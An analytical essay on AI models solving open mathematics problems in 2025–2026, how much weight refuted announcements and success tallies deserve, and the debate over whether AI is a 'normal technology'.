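In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that it had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports both statements. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported, because GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but Weil's claim required correct new proofs and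 a search that found no earlier ones.

Amateurs made the same mistake that Christmas, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 on Problem 333 and announced what they believed was the first solution. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. Ten days later, the pair had a solution to Problem 728. A proof-checking tool confirmed the logic, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

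The first historically important result came in May 2026. The unit distance problem, from 1946, is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's proposed limit, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI published the counterexample with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation".

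On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 more results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release within days in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63 per cent of the problems and special cases for another 27 per cent. It had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. About 42 per cent came with a full computer-checked proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the checked statements matched the original problems. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders could not see how much guidance the others had needed.

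Because three of the projects disclosed how many problems they tried, it is possible to compare their success rates.

| Project | Problems tried | New complete solutions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4, plus 9 forgotten ones found in old papers | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | About 234 | About 6% |

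The rates come from different lists of problems, so they do not measure progress precisely. OpenAI's list went well beyond Erdős problems and included many major problems, which makes its higher rate more impressive.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. A day later the community behind the proof-checking language Lean announced its "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

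### Counting the breakthroughs

A tally of solved problems can mislead if its author picks the problems afterwards. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, instead ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples, which some people had thought were AI's main strength, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

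The count weights every listed problem equally, and papers may mention a problem often because it is easy to explain. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses older lists, such as Hilbert's, as a rough measure but warns that the value of AI's contributions to mathematics is hard to quantify. In some fields, the number of new papers has doubled in under a year, which could reflect more discoveries or just more writing.

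Real achievements also attract hype. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) states that humans have produced "just 95 mathematical proofs" in 26 years, and AI more than 500 in a few months. Mathematicians publish many thousands of proofs a year, so the 95 can only be a count of well-known problems. The article, dated 6 December, also undersells AI by treating the Riemann proof as unconfirmed two weeks after the Lean community endorsed it.

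A famous proof may have no immediate practical use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He still thinks they matter, because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could build on them, and some of that work would have practical value.

### What a refuted boast can predict

Weil's post was wrong, but within three months a model from the same company had solved an open Erdős problem. A false announcement is evidence that the next model will fail only if false announcements are less likely when success is near.

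Suppose that in October 2025 someone gave AI an even chance of solving such a problem within a year. Suppose also that excited staff would make a false announcement half the time if success were far off, and 40 per cent of the time if it were close. After hearing about Weil's mistake, that person should lower the estimate only to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 44 per cent

The numbers are invented, but the effect will be small whenever enthusiasts exaggerate about as often in both situations. The mistake is better evidence about how carefully OpenAI staff checked their announcements at the time, and it is a good reason to ask for a literature search before believing the next announcement.

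Sceptics can also be right once and wrong later. *AI is Not Normal Technology* recounts that in 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch a year later.

A past success is equally weak support for a new product. Alpöge is an expert who used models unavailable to the public on a problem whose answer a computer could check. A company selling a legal chatbot may use a cheaper model, and its customers may be unable to recognise a bad answer. OpenAI's October project produced no publishable result on about nine in ten problems, and customers of a product with that record would receive its failures as well as its successes.

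### Is AI a normal technology?

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", the essay that later gave their newsletter its name. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that it will change ordinary life gradually. The technologies they call "normal" include major ones such as electricity and the internet.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building a useful product with it and getting people to change how they work. The last step took decades for earlier technologies. They also argue that AI's reliability lags behind its abilities, which slows adoption where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore oppose drastic policies meant to stop a superintelligent AI from escaping control, and prefer measures that help society withstand many kinds of harm.

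The essay's main adoption figures come from a survey, which found that 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but infrequently, for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The essay converts this into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. The second range is exactly a quarter of the first, so the calculation seems to use a 25 per cent productivity gain during the hours people use AI. The overall gain is estimated rather than measured in the economy, and the usage figures are more than two years old.

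*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of this but objects to the conclusion. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use sound points about benchmarks, reliability and slow institutions to make AI's impact seem smaller than it will be. In its view, slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about AI, and a gradual change can still be unprecedented. It also argues that the survey, which asked individual adults, missed some of the heaviest use by leaving out companies that build AI into their own software.

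The critic's best evidence is against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about human limits. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed matters, but argue that in many other areas people are already close to the best possible performance. The critic replies that predicting protein shapes and proving theorems don't depend mainly on speed, and that AI had already far surpassed people at the first and was starting to surpass them at the second. Later mathematical results have made this reply much stronger, but they don't settle whether AI can far outperform people at predicting crime or elections, where chance may limit both.

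Adoption has also been much faster in some fields than in others. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point in mathematics to July 2025, when AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Mathematicians who had thought AI too error-prone then began to experiment with it. A year later Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, had stopped trying to solve more because he no longer saw the point. A mathematician can try a new model the day it comes out, and a wrong proof harms nobody if someone catches it. Hospitals have had promising scan-reading software for about a decade but employ more radiologists than before, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

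The wider dispute is hard to check against later results because neither side ties its main claim to a date and a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as stating a worldview, and the critic says they could be completely right about slow adoption and still be wrong that AI is normal. The two sides nearly agree on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, a question on which the critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong.
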